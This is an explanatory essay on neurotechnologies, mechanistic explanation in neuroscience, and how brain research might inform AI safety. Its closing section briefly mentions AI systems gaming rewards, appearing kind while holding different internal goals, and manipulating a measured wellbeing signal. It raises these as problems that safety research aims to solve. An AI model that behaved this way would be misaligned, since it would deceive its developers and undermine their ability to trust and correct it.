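# Neurotechnologies that could explain human cognition in time to matter for AI development

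## The brain's signals and the terms used to compare methods

Neurotechnologies are instruments and techniques for recording, imaging, stimulating and mapping nervous systems. They include implanted electrodes, brain scanners, microscopes that film living cells, and machines that slice and photograph preserved tissue. Neuroscientists and doctors developed most of them to study the brain or treat disease. More recently, some researchers have begun to hope that explaining how human brains produce thought, motivation and judgement would help in building safe artificial intelligence (AI). The explanation would have to come soon to be useful, because AI is advancing over months while brain science usually takes decades. Whether a method could help in time depends first on what it measures.

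### Neurons and their signals

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branched fibres called dendrites and sends them along a single fibre called an axon. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, sodium ions rush into the cell and potassium ions then flow out. This produces an electrical pulse called a spike, which lasts about a millisecond. The spike runs down the axon to the synapses, the contact points with other neurons, where it triggers the release of a chemical transmitter. Depending on the transmitter and its receptor, the receiving cell becomes more or less likely to fire its own spike.

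A spike measures tens of millivolts inside the cell. Just outside, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*, it measures tens to hundreds of microvolts, roughly a thousandth as much, so an electrode has to sit very close to a neuron to register its spikes. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* gives the detection radius as about 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and places hundreds of neurons within it. That number looks high. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of the two species, reports about 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre in the temporal cortex of the mouse and 25,700 in that of humans, so a sphere of that radius would hold about 70 mouse neurons or 13 human ones. Many of them will rarely spike. Software sorts the recorded spikes by shape, and the spikes that it can assign to one neuron make up a single unit.

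Each spike also lets calcium into the cell. The calcium outlasts the spike, with a decay time of about 60 milliseconds (Roth and Ding, 2020, *From Neurons to Cognition*). Calcium imaging detects it by filming neurons that carry a fluorescent calcium sensor. When a neuron fires quickly, the traces of successive spikes run together, and the fast sensor that Roth and Ding describe could separate individual spikes only up to about 25 a second. Voltage imaging uses sensors of the membrane voltage, which are faster but harder to film.

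Synaptic inputs drive small currents through the fluid around the cells. In the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, many of the large neurons stand parallel to one another, so their currents add up. The sum over many cells is a field potential. Researchers call it a local field potential when they record it with a fine electrode inside the tissue, an electrocorticogram when the electrode lies on the surface of the cortex, and an electroencephalogram (EEG) when it sits on the scalp. According to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, the local field potential is typically about ten times larger than the EEG because the currents weaken as they pass through the cortex and skull. According to *Electrophysiological correlates of the BOLD signal for EEG‐informed fMRI*, the scalp signal mostly reflects the slower synaptic activity of large populations, with little direct trace of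 spikes.

Field potentials bear some relation to spikes. Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta*, recorded from 28 neurosurgical patients as they moved through a virtual environment. In the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming memories, they found rhythms at about 3, 7 and 15 cycles a second, and 59% of the neurons there tended to fire at a particular point in the cycle. *Human neuronal firing varies with the frequency of local field potential oscillations*, based on 19 epilepsy patients, reports that many neurons also change their firing rate as the frequency of the rhythm changes. But many different combinations of active cells can produce the same summed field, so a researcher cannot tell from a field potential alone which neurons fired.

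Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine that alter how readily neurons respond or how strongly synapses transmit. Their effects can spread over wide areas and last from seconds to minutes. Roth and Ding caution that this chemical signalling does not always match a neuron's electrical activity, so even a perfect record of spikes would miss some of it. This matters for explaining motivation, in which dopamine plays a large part. Sensors exist for only a few of the peptides (short chains of amino acids) found in the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, a large class of signalling molecules.

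Blood flow is the most indirect of the signals in common use. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen from the blood than it consumes, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) measures the resulting change in blood oxygenation, known as the BOLD signal. The response peaks roughly five seconds after the neural activity that triggers it, so neural events half a second apart blur together. Signals from neighbouring cells also blur together, because a cube of cortex three millimetres on a side, a common unit of such scans, would contain about 700,000 neurons at the human density given above.

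### The size of the human brain

The human brain has 86 billion neurons by the usual estimate, and a similar number of non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues place about 16 billion of the neurons in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that takes up a tenth of its volume. The rest of the brain contains fewer than a billion.

These numbers are less certain than their wide use implies. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of four male brains, whose counts ranged from about 79 to 95 billion. Four brains are enough to show only that the average for such men lies somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. The one other count Goriely found, made with the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84, averaged 67 billion, and the highest of the five was below the lowest of the four men. Age,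 brain weight or differences in laboratory procedure might explain the discrepancy, but nobody has shown which. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the familiar number and stressed how hard it is to obtain and study human brains after death. Lent helped devise the counting technique, and Lent's group produced the lower count. Lent also recommended caution in using such estimates, which comes close to conceding Goriely's statistical point.

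*The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons for the cortex alone, and with differences of 100% or more between individuals. This variation limits any claim to have modelled "the" human brain at full scale. It doesn't affect a choice between recording methods, because their reach differs by factors of thousands or millions.

Synapses are harder to count than cells. Tang and colleagues (2001), in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, sampled small blocks of tissue from the brains of five young men, counted the synapses under an electron microscope and scaled up by volume. Their average was 164 trillion for the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues, among other later authors, quote this as 164 trillion plus or minus 17%, but the 17% is the variation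 among the five brains, not a margin of error on the average. Pakkenberg and colleagues (2003), in *Aging and the human neocortex*, put the total at about 150 trillion. Either figure gives around 10,000 synapses per cortical neuron. Published estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Most human neurons fire slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues give a typical baseline of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second in the cortex and hippocampus, rising to 10 or 20 in some cortical neurons during a task. Schonhaut and colleagues recorded similar rates across 1,854 units, with a median of 2.0 spikes a second and the middle half between 0.8 and 5.0. Some of those units mixed the spikes of several cells, which raises the rate. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* reports lower rates from other recordings in human cortex, typically 0.1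 to 1.4 spikes a second, and attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how teams detect and sort spikes.

The averages may also be too high because an experimenter who advances an electrode until it registers activity will find the busiest cells first. Some neuroscientists have suggested that more than 90% of cortical neurons are silent for most purposes. Even so, at an average of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, 16 billion cortical neurons would produce 8 to 64 billion spikes every second.

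### The properties on which methods differ

A method's spatial resolution is the smallest distance at which it can tell two points apart. The body of a neuron is about 10 micrometres across, and a synapse is less than one. A method can produce a sharp picture without separating individual cells. For example, widefield imaging films the surface of a mouse's cortex through a single lens system, and each pixel typically combines the light of thousands of neurons (Machado, Kauvar and Deisseroth, 2022, *Multiregion neuronal activity*).

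Temporal resolution is the shortest time between two events that a method can still tell apart. Both the instrument and the signal can limit it. A faster camera does little for calcium imaging once the calcium signal changes more slowly than the camera records, and a faster fMRI scanner does not make blood flow respond sooner to neural activity.

Coverage is the share of the relevant neurons, or of the brain's volume, that a method measures at once. Published totals often add up many sessions, so they can overstate coverage. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a data set from the Allen Institute in Seattle with more than 200,000 units from 81 mice, but any one recording of that kind captures hundreds of units, or at most a few thousand. Simultaneous recording matters because it is the only way to see how neurons act on one another from moment to moment.

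Recording duration also involves two things, how long a method can record in one session and whether it can follow the same neurons across sessions. Machado and colleagues note that electrodes can record continuously for many days, but it is still hard to establish that a unit recorded on Friday is the same neuron as one recorded on Monday. Optical methods make it fairly easy to find the same cell again, but the light gradually bleaches the fluorescent sensor, which limits each session. Learning and changes of mood unfold over days or weeks, so a method that can't track the same neurons from one day to the next is poorly suited to studying them.

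Invasiveness is the harm or alteration that a method requires. EEG and functional MRI need no surgery. Electrodes that record spikes require opening the skull and piercing the brain, and calcium imaging in mammals usually requires a window in the skull and a foreign gene in the neurons. In 2020, Roth and Ding compared ten types of recording in rodents and marked only one, silicon electrodes, as applicable to humans. Surgeons have since used denser silicon probes during operations, but in late 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still judged optical recording of single neurons unworkable in people.

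Some methods work only on dead tissue. Electron microscopy can show every synapse in a sample, but technicians must first preserve the tissue chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. The resulting map shows the tissue's structure at one instant but not its activity.

The table gives orders of magnitude for five widely used methods, drawn mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Roth and Ding.

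| Method | Smallest detail | Shortest time | Coverage at once | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode in the brain | One neuron | Under 1 millisecond | Hundreds to a few thousand neurons | Surgery; possible in some patients |
| Calcium imaging | One neuron | Tens of milliseconds to 1 second | Up to about 1 million neurons in a mouse | Sensor gene and usually surgery; animals only |
| Functional MRI | Millimetres | Seconds | Whole brain | No surgery |
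| EEG | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Much of the cortex, as a blurred sum | No surgery |
| Electron microscopy | About 10 nanometres | None (a still image) | Whole fly brain, or 1 cubic millimetre of human cortex | Dead, sliced tissue |

No method in the table is best on every measure. Functional MRI covers the whole brain of a living person but can't resolve single neurons or fast events. An electrode can record both, but it misses nearly all of the brain. The same trade-off exists within a single family of methods. One microscope has imaged up to a million neurons across the surface of the mouse cortex at two frames a second, while voltage imaging in mice has reached 400 frames a second with a little over 300 neurons.

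A microscope that scans a laser point across tissue visits one place at a time, so it visits each neuron less often when it covers a larger area. The number of photons it can collect is also limited, so dividing them among more cells makes each cell's signal noisier. Because brain tissue scatters light, individual cells in the mouse can be resolved only to about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Most of these constraints do not apply to fixed tissue, which does not move or change, so a laboratory can spend months imaging it.

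### The absence of a complete recording

No method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded this in September 2025 after a survey focused on the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and humans. They chose the 90% threshold, but a lower one would change little. In the worm, researchers have recorded about half of the neurons at once. In the larval zebrafish, which is nearly transparent and has roughly 100,000 neurons, they have recorded about 80%, but with calcium imaging that was too slow to separate spikes. One of the largest such data sets follows some 70,000 neurons for two hours at one frame a second, in a fish whose head was held still. Voltage imaging in larval zebrafish has approached tens of thousands of neurons at speeds suited to spikes, but so far only in limited recordings.

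The phrase "whole-brain imaging" can mislead, because a method can image an entire brain without distinguishing individual neurons. One team has filmed the whole fruit fly brain at 28 frames a second, after surgically removing the air tubes that distort the light. But its images resolve only about 10 micrometres in depth, and most neurons in the fly's central brain have cell bodies 2 to 6 micrometres wide, so neighbouring cells merge.

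A million neurons is little more than 1% of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of the human brain at single-neuron resolution will never be possible, because the trade-off between resolution and coverage appears to come from physics rather than engineering. That is a strong claim about future instruments, but current ones certainly fall far short of complete recording. A high-density probe in a patient undergoing surgery has recorded about 100 neurons at once, or roughly one in every billion in the brain.

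## How to tell a mechanism from a correlation

A complete recording of a brain would show when every neuron fired, but it would not by itself explain what the firing accomplished or how the brain thinks. Only some kinds of discovery about the brain explain how it works.

### Four kinds of achievement

Locating a function means finding a part of the brain that the function depends on, or that becomes active when a person uses it. Neurologists do this when they find that a patient with damage to the hippocampus can no longer form new memories. Decoding content means using brain activity to work out what a person perceives, says or intends. Software can already turn the brain activity of some paralysed people into words, though nobody knows how the brain composes a sentence. Predicting activity means forecasting how neurons will respond, for example when an animal sees a picture for the first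 time. Explaining a capacity means showing how the parts of the brain produce it.

Someone who knew nothing about cars could do everything on this list except explain how a car works. They could show that the engine is important by having a mechanic remove it, which stops the car. They could tell the car's speed from the pitch of the engine, and use a good statistical model to forecast the pitch on the next hill. They could do all this without knowing that fuel burns in cylinders and pushes pistons.

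*Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, gave an influential account of mechanistic explanation. It describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce a regular change from a starting condition to a finishing one. An example is the chain of events at a synapse, from the arriving spike to the response of the next cell. The explanation has to show how each step brings about the next. Craver later proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. A researcher should be able to alter the capacity being explained by changing the part, and to alter the part by making the animal use that capacity. The sound of a heartbeat fails this test because muffling it would not change the flow of blood.

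The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand an information-processing system. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the steps and internal representations it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, but they use different steps and different parts. Marr compared trying to understand perception from neurons alone to trying to understand flight from feathers alone, and Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* discusses this comparison in a critique of recent neuroscience. A mechanistic explanation connects the levels, for example by showing which cells perform which steps of a decision. A psychological theory that describes the steps correctly, or a recording that captures the cells, may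 not show this on its own.

### The test for a mechanism

These ideas lead to five checks:

1. Researchers have identified the parts that do the work.
2. They have measured those parts at the scale and speed at which the parts operate.
3. When they perturb the parts, the outcome changes as the account predicts.
4. The account correctly predicts what happens under new conditions, which played no role in building it.
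5. Experiments have ruled out the rival accounts that would fit the same observations.

A mechanism's parts may be single cells, groups of cells or, in a computer, circuits made of many transistors, so listing a system's smallest components is not enough to identify its working parts. Measurements have to suit those parts. Functional MRI, for example, is too slow to show the order of events within a quick decision.

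Almost any damage to a brain changes something, so a change after a perturbation is weak evidence by itself. The account has to specify beforehand which change will follow, and preferably its direction and size. Testing it under new conditions matters because a model with enough adjustable quantities can fit any one set of data. It should also be compared with rival accounts, since quite different circuits can produce the same output, as can one circuit with different internal settings.

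No single instrument can pass all five tests. A microscope that only films neurons cannot perturb them, and a stimulator may change behaviour without revealing which cells responded. A method's value therefore depends partly on what researchers can combine it with. Locating a function usually only helps identify the parts involved. A decoder may not do even that, because it can work well on signals that merely accompany the process of interest.

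Neuroscience often falls short of this standard, though few neuroscientists would object to it. In *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience*, Gao (2026) writes that interpreting large descriptive data sets through mechanistic models is perhaps the field's most critical challenge, and calls for perturbation experiments to test the models' predictions.

### The microprocessor experiment

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore machines. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulator that reproduced the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*,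 *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each and treated every switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in small stores called registers, an arithmetic unit adds them and the chip stores the result. The adder inside that unit is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Electrical engineering undergraduates learn this hierarchy, so it was easy to judge how much of it each analysis recovered.

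The first analysis used the chip's wiring. An algorithm for finding cell types in brain maps sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into several groups. Some groups made sense, such as one of transistors that hold a stored state and another of transistors that connect the registers to a shared data line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how it processes instructions.

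Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 were each essential to only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that one game needed at that moment and the others did not. A neuroscientist who found similar cells in a brain might mistake them for cells specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

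Recordings of single transistors were just as misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to features of an image. Jonas and Kording examined five of them and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting that brightness. Pairs of transistors were weakly correlated, yet larger groups were far from independent, a pattern also seen in real neurons. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity of each region, as a local field potential does, and found brain-like rhythms that differed between regions, but these were by-products of the computation.

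Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one signal improve predictions of another, did slightly better. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction, and in *Donkey Kong* it detected communication between two parts of the decoder that operate independently. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

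The measurements covered every transistor, at full speed and without noise, but the analyses still did not identify the working parts because they never grouped the transistors into adders and registers. The experimenters also disabled transistors without first predicting what would happen, so the results could not confirm or refute a hypothesis. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a discussion of the experiment, concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

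Critics replied that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience called it an attack on a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski considered the comparison misleading. A brain's response to the same situation varies, unlike a chip's. Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and they rewire themselves as they learn, so they have no software separate from the hardware. Evolution has also specialised brains for tasks such as recognising an angry face, whereas the 6502 can run any program.

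These differences are real, but several of them should make the brain harder to understand than the chip. Spare circuits and constant rewiring make the effects of damage harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording accept that generalising from processors to brains requires care, and point out that their chip is deterministic, has far fewer modules and allows any manipulation an experimenter might want. The critics' better argument is specialisation. If a region of the brain does one job, a cell's responses may reveal more about that job than a transistor's do about a general-purpose machine.

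The experiment was also limited to the start-up of each game, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording did not run simple test programs, such as one that repeats a single addition, though they acknowledge that doing so would have made the lesions far more informative. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one process in roughly this way. So the study is strong evidence that more data and standard analyses will not produce an explanation on their own, but much weaker evidence against experiments that start with a specific theory and try to disprove it.

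### The fruit fly's compass

One such theory concerned the sense of direction. A fly, like a rat or a person, can keep track of which way it is facing for some time after the lights go out. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that a ring of neurons could do this in rodents. Each neuron in the ring stands for one direction. Neurons with similar directions excite one another and those with different directions inhibit one another, so activity gathers into a single "bump" whose position on the ring represents the animal's heading. The bump sustains itself without input. Theorists call this network a ring attractor because activity that strays from the single-bump pattern returns to it.

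Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a simple mathematical version. The strength of the connection between two neurons whose preferred directions differ by an angle *d* is

*a* + *b* cos(*d*) + *v* sin(*d*)

Here *a* is negative and inhibits the whole ring, while *b* is positive and makes connections between neurons with similar directions more excitatory. The last term depends on the animal's turning speed, *v*. When the animal is still, *v* is zero and the connections are symmetrical, so the bump stays put. When it turns, the connections become stronger in one direction around the ring and weaker in the other, and the bump moves. The model thus requires neurons that carry information about turning and push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise.

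Researchers found the parts in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the fly's brain. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held flies by the head under a microscope while the flies walked on a floating ball inside a screen. They used calcium imaging to film the entire population of what are now called compass neurons, whose dendrites divide the ring into wedges. A single bump of activity, a little over 80 degrees wide, moved around the ring as the fly turned. There was still only one bump when the screen showed a complicated scene or two identical stripes, so the neurons were not simply copying the image. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, though errors accumulated. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump's position sometimes persisted for more than 30 seconds, about a hundred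 times longer than the slow decay of the calcium sensor could explain.

At this stage the researchers could decode the fly's heading from its brain, and they had measured the right cells fast enough to follow its turns. But the sensor was too slow to show whether the bump represented the fly's current heading or the one it was about to take. More seriously, another circuit might have computed the heading and passed it to the compass neurons. Seelig and Jayaraman therefore described their findings as suggestive of a ring attractor.

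A perturbation could distinguish the two possibilities. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, gave the compass neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to create an artificial bump at a chosen place. The original bump faded away. After the laser went off, the artificial bump settled at a natural strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly around the ring. If the compass neurons only displayed another circuit's result, the original bump should have returned then.

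The same experiments tested several rival explanations. A simple winner-take-all circuit, in which the most active group silences the rest, would also produce a single bump, but that bump should sometimes vanish and reappear at a distant position, whereas the real one drifted gradually. An artificial bump also persisted in the dark, which ruled out explanations based only on a fading visual signal or on the properties of individual cells.

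Kim and colleagues then compared two versions of the ring model, one with broad excitation and one in which neurons excited only their near neighbours. The two behaved alike under ordinary conditions, so the team created unusual ones by stimulating one spot on the ring and then another, either 90 or 180 degrees away. They measured the laser power needed to make the bump jump. The local version predicted the same threshold at both distances, while the broad one predicted a higher threshold for the longer jump. The team found no significant difference between the thresholds at the two distances. A failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, but the strength of the input needed for a jump also matched the local version and was lower than the broad one required.

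Two other studies found the neurons that move the bump. According to *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, a separate population carries signals about turning speed and shifts the activity of the compass neurons. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that flies need these neurons to track their heading properly in the dark, and that stimulating them moves the bump predictably. Electron microscopy has since shown that the shifting neurons receive input from the compass neurons and connect back to them, as the theorists had proposed decades earlier.

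The experiments of Kim and colleagues did not show that the fly used the signal, because the artificial bump had little effect on its behaviour. Researchers later made the bump jump by stimulating the shifting neurons of flies that were walking in a steady direction. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that the flies typically turned to compensate, which returned the bump to its original place in 40% of trials. The flies evidently steer by the compass, though other influences must account for many of the remaining trials.

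According to the usual theory, a ring with as few neurons as the fly's should work badly, because the bump would drift towards a few headings and fail to register slow turns. Noorman and colleagues looked for these faults in walking flies and did not find them in the best performers. They then proved that a small ring can work smoothly if the strength of local excitation takes one of a few exact values. For a ring of six neurons there are three: 12, 4 and 2.4 in the units of their model. Noise or small departures from these values bring the faults back, so the fly must either tune its connections precisely or correct the errors in some way that the model lacks. The source of the inhibition is less certain than its effect. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023) was still comparing rival models of it, all built from the wiring map.

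Even so, the fly's compass passes all five checks as well as any circuit that supports a simple form of memory. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Vivek Jayaraman, whose laboratory did much of the work, called it the clearest example of a neural ring attractor. The experiments that controlled the bump came only two years after the first film of it, but the researchers had a specific theory that was already about twenty years old, an animal with a tiny brain, and genetic tools for reaching the right cells. Scientists first recorded heading neurons in mammals, but when Noorman and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had yet measured how those neurons connect to one another in mammals.

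### How coarse an explanation can be

The account of the fly's compass leaves out nearly everything about the cells, including ion channels, transmitters and almost all individual synapses. Engineers likewise explain a processor in terms of registers and adders and rarely mention transistors. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats this economy as part of understanding, and defines reverse engineering as a summary that is both faithful and economical. A list of every transistor's state would be faithful but not economical, while a statement such as "the amygdala handles fear" is economical but predicts too little for an experiment to show whether it is faithful.

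How much detail a summary needs depends on the question. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* compares models of the compass in the fruit fly and the locust, whose wiring differs. Both work as ring attractors, but the fly's pattern of inhibition lets it respond faster to a change of heading, and extra connections make the locust's circuit more tolerant of noise. Calling both circuits ring attractors is enough to explain how an insect stores a direction, but predicting how it would cope with a sudden turn or an unreliable signal requires the details of the wiring.

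In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) doubt that most of the brain will have simple explanations. They argue that evolution built nervous systems from accidents and improvised fixes, and that scientists still lack a general account of how wiring, genes and behaviour fit together even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. They therefore propose judging understanding by whether a model can simulate a circuit's activity, predict the effects of silencing cells or cutting connections, and generate realistic new wiring diagrams. A model that met the first two standards in a living brain would satisfy much of the test for a mechanism.

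The microprocessor is a difficult case for this proposal. Its simulator reproduces the chip's activity exactly and predicts the effect of disabling any transistor, but Jonas and Kording could run it indefinitely without learning how the chip computes. A simulation can also contain a hidden assumption. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* modeled the fly's compass by requiring in advance that the circuit behave as a ring attractor, then using an algorithm to search for connection strengths that would produce this behavior. The result shows that the known wiring can support a ring attractor, but it is not independent evidence that the fly has one.

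Jain and Lichtman may still be right that no short account of the human cortex exists. A faithful simulation would then be the best explanation available, and researchers could at least experiment on it far more freely than on a person. If a short account does exist, a simulation would make it easier to test candidate accounts, but someone would still have to propose them.

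## What AI developers could use, and by when

How detailed an explanation of the brain AI developers need depends on how they would use it. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents, first learn to predict text. Developers then adjust them through reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely. Choosing the reward is difficult because a model can learn to score well in ways its developers didn't want. Human brains also learn from reward, and most people grow up caring about others to some extent. Researchers have therefore proposed studying the brain to find a better reward, make AI perception more reliable and gather better evidence of what people value.

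### Reward and social motives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. In his account, the learning part consists of the cortex and several other areas, which begin life with little built-in knowledge. The steering part consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also regulate hunger and breathing, and it supplies innate rewards that shape what the other areas learn. Compassion and the wish for approval would develop from those rewards, and a developer who knew how they worked could try to write similar rewards for a machine.

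Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne make a related case in a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They suspect that current training changes a model's outward behaviour but not its internal goals, so a model could resemble a sociopath who has learned to act kindly. They also point out that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. The best wiring maps of mammalian brains cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex and leave out the deep structures that matter most for reward. Marblestone and Payne want complete brain maps of small mammals with contrasting social habits, such as mice and the monogamous prairie vole, to show which circuits differ.

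For this use, researchers would have to identify the types of cell involved, their connections and transmitters, the events that activate them, and how their output affects learning elsewhere. The structures are at least small compared with the cortex. But Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) caution in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a wiring map does not yield behaviour by itself, although it can strongly constrain an explanation when combined with recordings and models. Many of the signals in the hypothalamus are peptides, which are still hard to record.

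A developer would ultimately want a rule rather than a list of cells. The rule would state which circumstances produce reward, and how much, precisely enough for software to compute it. Finding it would take perturbation experiments, mostly in animals. A rule that explains why voles stay with their mates may not explain guilt or fairness in people, which seem to depend on abilities that voles lack.

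### Robust perception and training on brain data

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), is the broadest survey of the field. It assesses eight proposals, most of them against three goals: making AI cope with unexpected inputs, getting it to do what people mean, and checking that it works as intended. It favours proposals that would improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do.

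One of the roadmap's most concrete proposals concerns perception. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, one of its contributors describes an AI system that correctly labels a photograph of a pet dog as a chihuahua, but confidently labels it a microwave after someone adds carefully chosen noise too faint for a person to notice. Larger data sets and more computing power have not removed this weakness, and language models have a version of it too.

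Mineault and colleagues propose building digital twins of sensory areas, models trained to reproduce those areas' recorded responses. Researchers would then analyze the twins to find what makes them robust and build the same features into AI. They would need the responses of many individual neurons to a very wide range of images or sounds, but probably not a map of every synapse. Much of the data could come from animals.

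Developers could also train AI directly on brain data, by adjusting a model until its internal representations resemble those recorded from a brain. This requires no explanation of cognition. A developer would judge the result by whether the AI made fewer mistakes, so the method could succeed even if it failed every check in the test for a mechanism. Even coarse signals might help. McCay, Bain and Singh (2026) cite an experiment in which EEG recordings improved a language model's performance by changing how much weight it gave to different parts of its input. But a signal that improves performance need not improve safety.

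The remaining proposals range from inferring which quantities the brain minimises as it learns to using neuroscience methods to inspect artificial networks. Mineault and colleagues describe many of them as embryonic. They expect detailed biophysical simulation of a brain to take many years, but worry that a purely abstract account would leave out whatever makes brains robust. The Transmitter acknowledges that scientists poorly understand many of the aspects of thought most relevant to safety, including how people balance competing rewards and how they model other minds in order to cooperate.

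People are also an odd standard of safety, given their record of war, prejudice and self-deception. To address this, the roadmap proposes copying selected properties rather than whole minds. That is sensible, but it makes explaining human cognition more important. To copy a person's capacity for cooperation without the hostility to outsiders that often comes with it, a developer would have to know what produces each.

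### Values and judgement

Developers currently learn what people value mainly by asking them, for instance, which of two answers is better. *Cause Area*, a 2022 essay on which neurotechnologies philanthropists should develop first, suggests reading moral judgements from the brain as well. A scanner might detect an intuition or a doubt that someone never voices, or help separate a judgement from the self-serving reasoning around it. The essay also describes possible models of many individuals' judgements, which an advanced AI could consult as a "moral parliament" because real people would answer too slowly.

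A decoder might need only a coarse recording of the whole brain to predict whether a person will call an act right or wrong, but its prediction would add little to asking the person. To tell a considered judgement from disgust, habit or self-interest, researchers would need to know how the brain weighs these against one another. They would have to record the neurons that evaluate options, at the speed of a decision, and perturb them to see whether the judgement changes. This work would have to be done in people, because other animals can't report moral judgements, and it would require more capable instruments than any other proposed use.

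It has problems that better instruments would not solve. *Cause Area* acknowledges that values may belong to groups of people rather than to any single brain. An AI rewarded for raising a measured sign of wellbeing might also learn to manipulate the sign without improving wellbeing.

### The 2023 workshop

In January 2023, sixteen researchers and specialists spent two hours ranking ideas of this kind, which they sorted into six groups. The groups included whole-brain emulation, which would reproduce a brain's outputs in a computer by reproducing the internal processes that cause them; brain-computer interfaces that supply a reward signal for AI; and "cyborgism", the close combination of people with AI tools. Separate teams then ranked the groups by development time, feasibility and likely effect on AI safety. The ideas with the largest expected effect tended to be the slowest and least feasible.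 Cyborgism was an exception, as participants considered it slow and difficult but did not expect a correspondingly large benefit.

These rankings record opinions about six items, from teams that chose their own members. The team judging impact assumed that each idea would succeed, and the team judging time assumed that neuroscience would go very well. Nobody volunteered to rank cost, so the organisers did it in a hurry. The trade-off is still plausible. A headset that records a coarse reaction already exists, but it can't show much about why the person reacted. Emulation might preserve everything relevant, but it needs measurements that nobody can make yet.

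The participants recommended exploring many approaches because they could not tell which would work. They also suggested that a technology that adds more to AI's capabilities than to its safety should perhaps not count as safety work.

### Objections

Time is the most obvious difficulty. *Cause Area* estimated in 2022 that, with concerted effort, neurotechnologies then in development could meaningfully help AI safety in 10 to 20 years, or between 2032 and 2042. It drew on the history of earlier devices, such as electrode arrays for the cortex, which went from an idea in 1980 to a first patient in 2004. The estimate already allows for research needing only a few volunteers rather than a mass market.

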